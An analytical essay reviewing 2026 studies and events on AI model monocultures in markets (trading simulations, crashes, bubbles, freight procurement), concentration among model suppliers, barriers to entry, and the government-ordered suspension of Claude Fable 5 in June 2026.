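With all three models tested, the price followed value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. When every trader was an AI, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the price had stayed at $100, the average gap would have been $10. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively, ordering about 1.5 units for each dollar of mispricing, while Sonnet ordered about 1.15.

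So the most accurate price came from a complete monoculture. This counts against the claim that markets need independent traders, but the test was easy. Every AI trader already had a fair idea of the asset's value, so there was little left for trading to reveal, and traders who order at random are easy to beat.

The result reversed when Ross and colleagues gave all the AI traders the same misleading commentary, and the price became less accurate as the AI share rose. In every round, each AI trader read eight comments, all claiming that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high. AI traders alone produced an average error five to seven times that of noise traders alone. Gemini's orders moved the price towards value 68% of the time, Haiku's 54% and Sonnet's 42%. With ordinary comments that pointed in different directions, all three models' orders had done so every time.

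Belief in the commentary can't fully explain an error of that size. If the price starts at $100, random orders should leave an average error of at least about $10, so the AI traders' error must have been around $50 or more. Traders who took 30% off the true value would have left an error of about $31. The AI traders apparently pushed the price well past the level the comments implied.

This was a severe test because every trader received the same comments in every round, the only contrary evidence was the signal those comments disputed, and at the highest AI shares almost no traders had read anything else. Ross and colleagues also ran each version only three times. Still, the experiment clearly shows that agreement among traders makes a price more accurate when their shared information is good and less accurate when it is bad.

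The claim in the paper's title, that better models can be riskier, is based on a separate experiment. Seven models each decided how much to trade in 64 market situations. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and value, then compared what remained. The remainders were more similar between more capable models. The researchers estimated that averaging any number of models could remove only about half of the variance in a single model's remainder, so a whole market of them would reduce that variance only about as much as two independent traders would.

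That estimate is probably too pessimistic because it uses the average of five answers from each model. Averaging removes some of the random variation between answers, which would partly cancel out in a real market. Ross and colleagues also did not run a market to test whether more similar models did more harm. They argue that buying models from more developers would not solve the problem, because sharing a developer made no detectable difference to how similar two models were. But at most four of the 21 pairs they compared shared a developer, so they could have missed a substantial difference.

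### How many AI traders it takes to cause a crash

Wang and Saxena looked for the point at which similar decisions cause a crash. They first asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash what to do with 300 shares in 108 market situations. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. When the report appeared, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two models sold every time. They sold all or nearly all of the shares.

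Simulated traders then followed these recorded decisions for an hour in a market for a share worth $100. Each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, though not all at the same moment. The market also contained value traders, who bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of 5% or more as a crash.

Without AI traders, the false report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 traders that followed DeepSeek's decisions, it caused a crash in 2% of runs. This rose to 30% with 150 traders, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. Results for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

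The crashes depended on how quickly the shares came to market. The price stops falling once value traders buy as fast as others sell, so a steady sale should lower it by roughly

shares sold per second / 80

dollars. In one test, a large investor sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula predicts a fall of $2.50, and the simulated price fell 2.6%. Four hundred AI traders own the same number of shares, but after the false report they sell them within about four minutes. Allowing for the one trader in 15 who never receives the report, that is 467 shares a second, which should lower the price by $5.83. In the simulation it fell further, by about 9.6%, because each trader sold everything in one order and because trades moved the price more once it had become volatile.

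Spreading the sales out therefore made crashes less likely. When each trader made decisions on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 traders crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%. Dividing each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 traders but not with 400.

AI traders could also cause a crash without any false news. Once DeepSeek's traders had lost money, they often sold as the price fell. When the large investor sold its 120,000 shares, 300 of these traders turned the 2.6% dip into a crash in 94% of runs. Luna's traders didn't trade on price changes alone, so they had no effect on the dip.

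Mixing models protected the market only where the models behaved differently. Wang and Saxena simulated a shock like the crash of 2010, when American share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. Without AI traders, the simulated price fell 9.2%. It fell 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek traders, but only 12.8% with an equal mix of the three models, because a third of the traders followed Luna. All three models usually sold on the false report about an investigation, so a mix of 200 traders still crashed the market in 92% of runs. The models differed on two other false reports, which had moved real markets in 2013 and 2023. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 cases, usually because the reports were unconfirmed, while the other models nearly always sold.

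Crashes would be harder to cause in the shares of a large company than in these simulations, where the market was about as thin as that for a rarely traded share. In deeper simulated markets, the number of traders needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to the depth, so a market five times as deep needed up to 1,500. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. But those accounts would all have to own the same share and follow the same model's decisions.

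### Which controls prevented the crashes

Wang and Saxena added several controls to the market. The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek traders, except in the first row.

| | False report | Large investor's sale | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI traders | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| AI traders, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze on AI traders' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
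| Loss limit that stops an AI trader | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Only the pause that US exchanges use | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The freeze stops new orders from AI traders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. It works because it follows a fixed rule, without waiting for a model's output. It also sometimes stops trading when it doesn't need to. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek traders 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini traders 2.4 times.

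A loss limit helps if it stops an AI trader from trading, but not if it makes the trader sell. When Wang and Saxena used stop-loss orders, which sell automatically after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each sale pushed other traders past their limits, much as one fund's sales may have done to other funds in 2007.

The exchanges did not pause trading after the false report. They pause it when the price reaches a limit 5% from its average over the previous five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds. The AI traders sold over about four minutes, so that average fell along with the price.

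None of the three controls that worked requires traders to use different models, so brokers and regulators could prevent some of the dangers of a monoculture without ending it. Similar rules already exist for older trading software. American brokers must block orders above preset limits, and European firms must be able to cancel all their orders at once. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for AI trading systems and found none that describes a way to halt trading without first consulting the model.

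But a freeze can't establish the right price. In the simulated crashes, the price recovered within minutes because value traders kept buying. If investors who now judge value for themselves came to rely on the same models as everyone else, there would be fewer such buyers. Halving the value traders' demand gives some idea of the effect. In the crash modelled on 2010, the price then fell by 18.4% without AI traders and by 31.6% with 400 of them.

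### When traders have to discover the price

In both of these markets, someone already knew roughly what the asset was worth. But buyers and sellers often know only what a thing is worth to themselves, a problem Hayek thought prices solve. To test whether AI traders could solve it, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962.

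Eleven buyers and eleven sellers trade a single good. Each buyer has a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, both ranging from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. They trade in a double auction, in which buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their offers until someone accepts. The competitive price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers will supply, is $2. At that price, the traders exchange six units and gain $7.50 in total. Nobody knows the competitive price in advance, but Smith's human traders got close to it within five rounds.

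Struski and colleagues ran ten markets with each of three models. The table compares results from the fifth and final round. Price dispersion is how far prices typically were from $2, as a percentage.

| | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human traders | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | no figure |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
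| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, moved fairly steadily towards the competitive price. The larger models lost between a quarter and a third of the possible gains in the final round. Their main weakness was bargaining. Most traders improved on the best bid or offer one cent at a time, and GPT-5.4 usually accepted a trade only when almost no gap remained. Many of its rounds reached the 300-turn limit while traders who could have gained from a deal were still waiting for a better one.

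Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have led to more trades, but they argue that a slow market is also less efficient. They are cautious about the smaller model's success because they didn't design the experiment to compare model sizes. The human figures seem to come from a single session, so another group of people might have done somewhat worse.

The experiment provides little evidence about monoculture. Every market contained only copies of one model, so the results can't show whether a mixture of models would have traded more efficiently. They do show that a model can be very capable in other ways and still be bad at revealing its information through trade.

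### Bubbles, and markets with several models

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, compared markets that contained one model with a market that contained six. (Maxime Saxena is the coauthor here, and Nitesh Saxena of the crash simulations.) They used an experiment in which six traders forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5% interest, so the asset is worth 3 / 0.05, or 60. The price in each period is

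(average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

If all traders forecast the asset's true value of 60, the price is 60, but if they all forecast 100, the price is about 98. Traders are paid more the closer their forecasts are to the price, so each would receive about 93% of the maximum payment for forecasting 100, even though the asset would be more than 60% overpriced. A shared mistake is therefore almost self-fulfilling, because the market removes only about a twentieth of it.

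Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets with copies of itself. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value of 60, for at least three periods. Four models formed bubbles in every run, and another did so in 40% of runs. GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Google's Gemini Flash kept the price at or very close to the asset's value. The remaining seven models formed no bubbles, but their forecasts were biased in other ways. Human traders had formed bubbles in five of six markets.

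These results show that a monoculture's behavior depends heavily on which model it uses. Copies of Gemini 3 Flash priced the asset perfectly, while copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B formed a bubble every time.

The mixed market contained six different models, only two of which formed bubbles when they traded with their own copies. It still produced a bubble in about half of 50 runs. In some runs, the price was calm for the first 25 periods and then rose sharply, so a long calm period did not rule out a later bubble.

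Diversity didn't prevent these bubbles, partly because models that could work out the asset's value stopped using it. Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen. Gemini began by forecasting the asset's value, 60, but this earned it little while the price was rising, so it switched to forecasting what the others would do. It then earned an average of 535 per period, while the Qwen traders earned 388. The bubbles also burst faster, with the price falling by half in about six periods after the peak, compared with nine when all six traders were Qwen.

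In the same position, GPT-5 Mini changed its forecasts more cautiously and made the bubbles build more slowly, but it earned only 320 per period. Investors who choose models by their earnings will choose Gemini here, even though it makes the market less stable.

Saxena and colleagues tested only one mixture of six models, and other mixtures might be more stable. Some of the stronger models recognized the original experiment, published in 2008, though none could recall how high prices rose in its bubbles. Even so, the new results are good evidence that different models don't automatically correct one another.

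### Why the experiments give different results

Much of the difference comes from what traders know. AI traders priced the asset well when Ross and colleagues gave each of them a good estimate of its value. The traders in Smith's auction had no such estimate and could find the right price only if enough of them accepted trades, so reluctance to trade did much more damage there.

Shared information also seems to matter at least as much as a shared model. Copies of one model kept the price accurate until they all read the same misleading comments. In the crash simulations, models from three different companies sold in response to the same false report. A broker that let customers choose among five models but supplied every model with the same news service might therefore do little to reduce the risk. An experiment could test this by giving different news to copies of one model and the same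 news to different models, then comparing the errors in price, but none of the four experiments does so.

A market's rules determine whether traders profit from disagreeing with the price. In the crash simulations, a value trader who buys at $91 makes money when the price returns to $100. In the forecasting market, a trader who keeps forecasting 60 while the price climbs to 700 earns nothing and has only a sixth of the influence on the price. Real markets have features of both. An investor who buys after a crash may profit within minutes, but a fund manager who bets against a bubble can lose her clients long before it bursts.

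### How concentrated the suppliers are

Financial firms now buy most of their foundation models from a few developers. *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) found that 76% of the financial firms that responded to its survey used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These figures add up to 183%, so the average firm used at least 1.8 of the four. The three largest cloud providers, which rent out the computers that run such software, served more than 80% of firms.

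The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, measured concentration by asking firms to name their suppliers. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports that the top three suppliers in each category received 73% of the answers for cloud computing, 44% for models and 33% for data. Outside suppliers provided a third of all uses of AI, up from 17% two years earlier. Foundation models accounted for only 17% of uses, though that share has probably grown since.

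On both measures, cloud computing appears very concentrated. Using models from several developers would not protect a firm from a cloud outage if all the models ran on the same cloud. But neither survey measures how many trades depend on a particular model. A bank that uses ChatGPT only to summarize emails counts as an OpenAI customer, as does one that lets it choose investments.

### What regulators warn about and what has happened

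Regulators have so far warned about the risks of AI in financial markets more than they have measured them. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said that efforts to monitor AI were "still at an early stage". It found dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets especially hard to monitor, because data are scarce, AI systems are opaque and the technology keeps changing. In 2024, the Board had already named concentration among suppliers as a key vulnerability.

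The Bank of England told Parliament in 2026 that a group of regulators and companies was working on concentration risks, including those from outside model suppliers. It also planned another survey of firms that year. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers that cyber disruption could spread between countries through shared technology providers, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* (2026).

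Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden has also warned that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison, and that new regulation may be necessary, according to Constantin's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined in November what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. The simulations make these warnings plausible but don't show how likely such events are.

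The most relevant recent event was a sharp fall in the shares of AI and semiconductor companies in July 2026. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's committee attributed the fall to doubts about whether those companies could sustain their earnings and investment plans. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports that the Bank also thought "an unwinding of stretched positions" made the fall worse, as investors sold holdings to reduce their debts. The fall did not spread to core markets.

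As in August 2007, investors with similar holdings sold together. But they were selling holdings in AI companies, and the Bank's explanation doesn't involve AI models making the same trades. No regulator appears to have publicly traced a real market disruption to shared language models.

That is only weak evidence that none has occurred, since regulators can't easily observe which models influence which trades. Khandani and Lo could reconstruct what happened in August 2007 from share prices because they knew the kind of strategy the funds followed. To investigate a crash among AI traders in the same way, regulators would need to know which models the traders used, what news the models had been given and what advice they had produced. Brokers could keep such records, but someone would have to require them to before the crash.

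## Whether new suppliers and new model developers can still enter

Someone who thinks an established company is wrong may have to start a rival, which takes longer than trading against a wrong price but can correct larger mistakes. For example, researchers at Google devised the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI, then a small newcomer, was the first to bet on such models. Their rapid rise took Google's AI laboratories by surprise, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). OpenAI had to find investors, but it didn't have to persuade Google's managers that they were wrong, and ChatGPT's users then showed that the bet was right.

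A newcomer needs customers willing to try its product and the means to make it. Consolidation could make customers harder to find if buyers leave their choices to AI models that all tend to select the same established suppliers. It could also make production too expensive for a new firm if it requires AI that only large companies can afford.

### New carriers in a market where AI models choose

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market in which AI models choose trucking companies (carriers) for companies with goods to move (shippers). Each of the 50 shippers sends one load a day for 30 days and has 20 carriers to choose from. Most runs use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and others use Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for comparison.

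For each load, the model receives a list of carriers with each one's price, customer rating, number of rated shipments, daily capacity and route specialty. It also receives the results of the shipper's last five loads and the shipper's main priority, such as cost or reliability. It then ranks its top three carriers, and the load goes to the first with room left that day. If all three are full, the load does not ship that day and the shipper bears the cost of the delay.

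The market responds to these choices in three ways:

- **Capacity.** The carriers can together haul 1.3 times the expected demand, but none can haul more than 70 tons a day, which is less than a tenth of what the shippers send.
- **Prices.** A carrier with room for 50 tons that receives requests for 100 raises its price by 10% the next day. One with spare room lowers its price.
- **Ratings.** Each completed shipment earns a positive review with a probability equal to the carrier's true reliability. A carrier that nobody uses gets no reviews. In one simulated market, four carriers started with none, while the best established had up to 180.

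On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run, and the top three together received 79% on average. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the same market to all three models, the top choice was the same for each, a cheap and reliable carrier with an established record. All the shippers used the same prompt, so real buyers would probably agree less.

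The favourite soon lost most of its lead. In one run, its price reached the permitted maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 on the study's scale and halved shippers' gains from trade.

New carriers avoided the cold-start trap that suppliers without a record often face, in which nobody hires them, so they never get a record. Field research has found this trap among human workers. One carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 started with a rating of 0.25, because three of its first four reviews weren't positive. It went on to serve 81 of the month's 1,500 loads, slightly more than an equal share, and its rating rose to 0.84.

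Ezaki and colleagues credit this mainly to the limits on capacity. The favoured carriers had to turn loads away, and the models then tried cheap carriers with few or no reviews. When prices adjusted at a fifth of the normal speed, carriers that had started without ratings still served 160 loads, compared with 196 at the normal speed. But prices still moved, so this doesn't fully separate the effect of capacity from that of prices. Loads average 16 tons, so 37 requests come to about 590 tons, more than eight times what the largest carrier can haul. At the slowest speed, that carrier's price would still rise by about 15% after one day. A run with fixed prices would have isolated the effect of capacity better.

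### Whether the market's rules or the models decide

Ezaki and colleagues conclude that whether the early concentration lasts depends on the market's institutions, not the models. The table shows the three most popular carriers' share of recent first choices at the end of the month, when every shipper could see all 20 carriers.

| Who chooses, and what they see | Share of the top three carriers |
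|---|---|
| Random choice | 18% |
| GPT, usual information | 46% |
| GPT, true reliability instead of ratings | 46% |
| GPT, ratings that never update | 43% |
| GPT, remaining capacity also shown | 29% |
| GPT, Claude and Gemini in equal parts | 41% |
| Gemini only | 51% |
| Claude only | 25% to 31% |

Changing the rules to show how much room each carrier had left cut the top three carriers' share by 17 percentage points and doubled the shippers' gains, because the models stopped sending loads to carriers that were already full. Better information about quality made no detectable difference.

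But the models matter at least as much. Under identical rules, Gemini's shippers ended up at least 20 points more concentrated than Claude's, and no change in the displayed information made as large a difference. Ezaki and colleagues also tried a fixed formula that scored carriers the same way for every shipper. With this formula and the same capacity limits and price rule, carriers delivered only 23% of loads. Limits and rising prices spread demand only if buyers respond to them, and some buyers respond much more than others. The conclusion about institutions is therefore too strong, and Ezaki and colleagues partly concede this by writing that a shipper's choice of model affects the whole market.

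Mixing the three models did little to reduce concentration. The mixture's result, 41%, is about the average of the models' separate results. If the models had preferred different carriers, the mixture should have been less concentrated.

The length of the list had a larger effect. With GPT, the top three's share stayed between 26% and 31% when each list showed ten carriers or fewer, then rose to 40% with 15. The simulated platform filled each list at random, so a list of three left out the favourite 85% of the time and the shipper had to choose another carrier. Newcomers were as likely to be listed as any other carrier, so short lists did them no particular harm. The simulation doesn't cover a platform that fills its short lists with highly rated suppliers, as a real one might. New suppliers would then get no trials, even if the models would have chosen them from a list.

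It also makes things easier for newcomers. A "new" carrier is only one that starts without reviews, and no carrier enters or leaves during the month, so a new carrier can wait until the favourites have no capacity left without falling behind on its truck payments.

The simulation is better evidence that newcomers can get trials than that good suppliers displace bad ones, because reliability has no effect in it on whether goods arrive. In the last week of one run, shippers told to put reliability first paid an average of 1.48 for deliveries that the study values at 1.2. They could not have learned from what happened to their loads that they were overpaying.

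### What it costs to develop a model

When a popular trucking company's trucks are full, other companies get the work it can't take. A model developer can usually serve more customers by running the same model on more chips, so a new developer can't count on getting customers its rivals have no capacity to serve.

The developer also spends a great deal before its first sale. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and $50 a year to serve each customer. With 100 million customers, the first-year cost is $60 per customer, but with 10 million it is $150. Korinek and Vipra argue that such economies of scale could push the market towards concentration, as could economies of scope, which arise because one model can do many kinds of work. They also worry that the market could tip towards a single leader, and that developers could combine with the companies that supply them or use their models.

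Korinek and Vipra described a fiercely competitive market in September 2024. A year earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model, but by then 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons by users, the top model's expected win rate against the fifth-ranked one was only 57%. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 18 months. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three 17 months later, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

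Fierce early competition may even lead to concentration later. When products are close substitutes, rivals undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Developers then can't recover the cost of training and can continue only while investors expect large profits later. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology.

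Newcomers also often depend on incumbents for money. By 2024, Microsoft had put $11 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon and Alphabet had invested in Anthropic. A developer may struggle to raise such sums if all the large technology companies reject its ideas, even though those are the ideas that new entrants are most useful for testing.

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, including spending on Microsoft products that ran on them, and Google had 7%. In the 2026 Cambridge survey of financial firms, OpenAI still came first, but Google and Anthropic also had many customers. The two sources aren't comparable, because one measures spending across the market and the other counts firms in one industry. Still, they suggest that OpenAI's early dominance has weakened. Google was already a giant, but Anthropic is a new entrant, founded in 2021 by former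 OpenAI employees.

Developers appear to need more computation than before to train a leading model, but less to surpass an older one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 24 times as much computation to train as GPT-4. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, took about a quarter as much as GPT-4, yet it scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests (148 against 126).

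Kimi K2.5 also came within two points of GPT-5, which was less than six months older and took an estimated 11 times as much computation. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, and computation is only part of the cost, which also includes salaries and serving customers. Even so, a company willing to stay slightly behind the leaders can apparently enter for much less than they spend.

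### Seventeen changes of lead

GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index for about a year. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead had changed 17 times by June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and that the longest stay since GPT-4's was just over three months.

That record makes it hard to conclude that the market has already tipped, but it overstates how open the market is to newcomers. It tracks how long each model stayed on top, so a developer can end a stay by replacing its own model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, outscored its GPT-5.4 Pro seven weeks after that model's release. Some changes in the lead may also be noise. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored less than a point more than GPT-5.3 Codex, while the confidence interval for each score is more than ten points wide.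 The developers with the highest scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) were also all in Korinek and Vipra's top five in 2024.

Open-weight models are better evidence that newcomers can catch up. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best open models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The average lag since January was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025.

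A start-up that can't afford the best closed model, or loses access to it as Claude Fable 5's customers did in June 2026, can therefore run an open model only a few months behind. This depends on developers continuing to give their models away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta opened its first Llama model in 2023 because it was too far behind to compete otherwise. By April 2026, Meta had nearly caught up, and it sold access to its Muse Spark model without releasing the weights. Other developers may also find openness less attractive once they no longer need it.

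The top-ranked model can change often even if rival models make mostly the same mistakes, because a ranking depends only on how many questions each model misses. Suppose model A leads on a 100-question test, missing questions 1 to 20. A rival then releases model B, which misses only 1 to 18, and A's developer responds with a successor that misses 1 to 16. The lead has changed twice, but each new leader misses only questions that the previous leader also missed. Someone who used B to check the original model A's answers would catch two of A's 20 errors.

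Now suppose a model C misses questions 79 to 100. Its 22 errors mean it never ranks first, but it would catch every mistake the others make. Buyers who always choose the top-ranked model would never use it. The comparisons of real models' errors suggest that leading rivals are more like A and B than like A and C, though less extreme.

Changes in which developer leads the rankings are stronger evidence that developers face consequences for their errors than that they are independent of one another. If customers follow the rankings, a developer that makes a bad decision can lose business within weeks, which gives it a strong reason to find its errors. It is less clear how many customers do. In 2024, OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue even though many rivals had caught up with its original GPT-4.

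### Whether cheap AI helps small firms enter

Most new companies, such as shops, clinics and trucking firms, will need AI mainly as a tool and will never train a model. On 12 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in a speech at Yale that AI could make it harder for such firms to compete. He argued that large businesses could afford to keep investing in the most advanced systems, while smaller ones lost market share and gained less in productivity. According to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*, he also said that competition among AI companies had so far kept access "fairly broad", and that less advanced models could meet many of a small firm's needs.

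Barr says this could happen but doesn't predict it. He gives his reasons more clearly in an earlier speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), which follows Korinek and Vipra on economies of scale and adds that AI helps its developers build better AI. A company with the best model could then improve faster than its rivals and pull further ahead. So far, the frequent changes of lead are evidence against this. The open models' lag has grown by about a month, which fits his argument, but the change is too small to be strong evidence.

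A lag of a few months hurts some small firms more than others, depending on what they do. A plumber who uses AI to write invoices will hardly notice it, but a new investment fund may repeatedly lose money trading against a rival with a better model.

Barr (2025), in *AI And Central Banking*, reports that three in four large companies were using generative AI in 2024, while surveys put smaller companies' use in the high single digits. By July 2026 he described adoption among small businesses as rapid and called it a strong signal of the technology's value to entrepreneurs. But adoption is weak evidence about entry, because an established hairdresser who starts using ChatGPT raises the adoption figures without adding a competitor.

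The best evidence that cheap AI helps newcomers is an experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, which Barr cites. College-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first alone and then with AI. AI cut the time they took by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%, and those who had done worst alone improved most.

That last result is the one that matters for entry, because a founder often has to do her own accounting, legal work and advertising, some of it badly, while an established company employs people for each. Both can buy the same AI, so it will make her more competitive only if it helps her more than it helps the company, as a tool that helps the weakest most should.

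But nobody in the experiment started a company, and writing good reports is a small part of running one. Barr himself says it is too early to know how much AI will help entrepreneurs. A more direct test would compare how many new firms open and survive in trades where AI is very useful and in trades where it isn't, before and after cheap models became available.

Even if more firms open, they will correct incumbents' errors only if some of their founders disagree with the incumbents. Founders are less likely to disagree if they use AI to choose their ideas as well as to do their accounts, because they may get similar advice, like the café owners who all ask one model what to stock.

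## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A business that relies on one AI model needs it to be available as well as accurate. In June 2026, every customer of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, lost access to it on the same evening. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government's intervention had led a developer to suspend general access to a model.

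### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, after a report that users could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disagreed with the order but complied by disabling both models for all customers.

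The order didn't bar Americans, but it covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a Canadian engineer in Seattle, and even Anthropic's own foreign staff. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that US export rules treat giving a foreign national access inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the model down for everyone.

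On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, with cloud platforms to follow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a stricter filter that sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company admitted that the filter would also block harmless coding requests more often.

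### What users lost

Paying companies lost Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else. The State of AI reports that running sessions failed with errors, new requests went to a weaker model, and Amazon's cloud service withdrew both models at Anthropic's request. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, the software company Vercel told customers it didn't know if or when the model would return.

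A customer who could reach Fable 5 through both Amazon and Vercel still lost access, because the order applied to the model itself.

The best evidence on how the loss affected people's work comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), which counted the GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) of 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. While Fable 5 was available, 82% of the pull requests that credited Claude named Fable 5. When it was suspended, the programmers switched within a day. During the suspension, under 1% of the pull requests that credited Claude named Fable 5, and 75% named Opus 4.8.

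They didn't slow down, either. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release and 5.0 during the suspension. They also had about as much of their work accepted. Relative to programmers who had never used the model, the share of their pull requests accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (95% confidence interval: −1.4 to 4.3).

These figures make it unlikely that many of the programmers stopped work, but they can't show whether the work became harder or worse. In a sample that Hua checked, programmers had accepted 95% of the pull requests themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. The figures also don't measure how long each change took to write. Fable 5 was named in only 14% of the pull requests these programmers opened in its first three days, so most of their steady output did not visibly involve it.

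After Fable 5 returned, only 27% of the pull requests that credited Claude named that model. This figure may overstate how many programmers stayed away, because one programmer's customized credit line accounts for most of the pull requests that named no model. Excluding all the pull requests that named no model, the share is about 41%. Programmers also had reasons to stay away that were unrelated to the shutdown. Anthropic had just released another model, Sonnet 5, and planned to charge subscribers separately for Fable 5, as Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported.

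Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models, roughly indicates how much business Anthropic lost. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, calculates that Anthropic's share of this traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% two weeks later, and concludes that Chinese competitors, especially GLM-5.2, took the business. But GLM-5.2 came out four days after the shutdown at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and would probably have won customers anyway. Total traffic was also growing, and by the post's figures, Anthropic's rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in the week before the release to 5.6 trillion in the last full week of the suspension.

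### Why the loss was small

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, which is too short for a bank or hospital to rebuild its work around a model. The research firm Forrester also judged the direct loss limited for this reason, *Quantitative Analysis* reports. Some large companies hadn't begun to rebuild their work around Fable 5. Microsoft had reportedly restricted its employees' use of the model because of Anthropic's rules on keeping customer data, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order*.

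Customers also had an obvious replacement in Opus 4.8, which came from the same company, worked with the same tools and needed no new contract. It scored about 11 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test, but Hua suggests that it could already do most of the work programmers give to AI.

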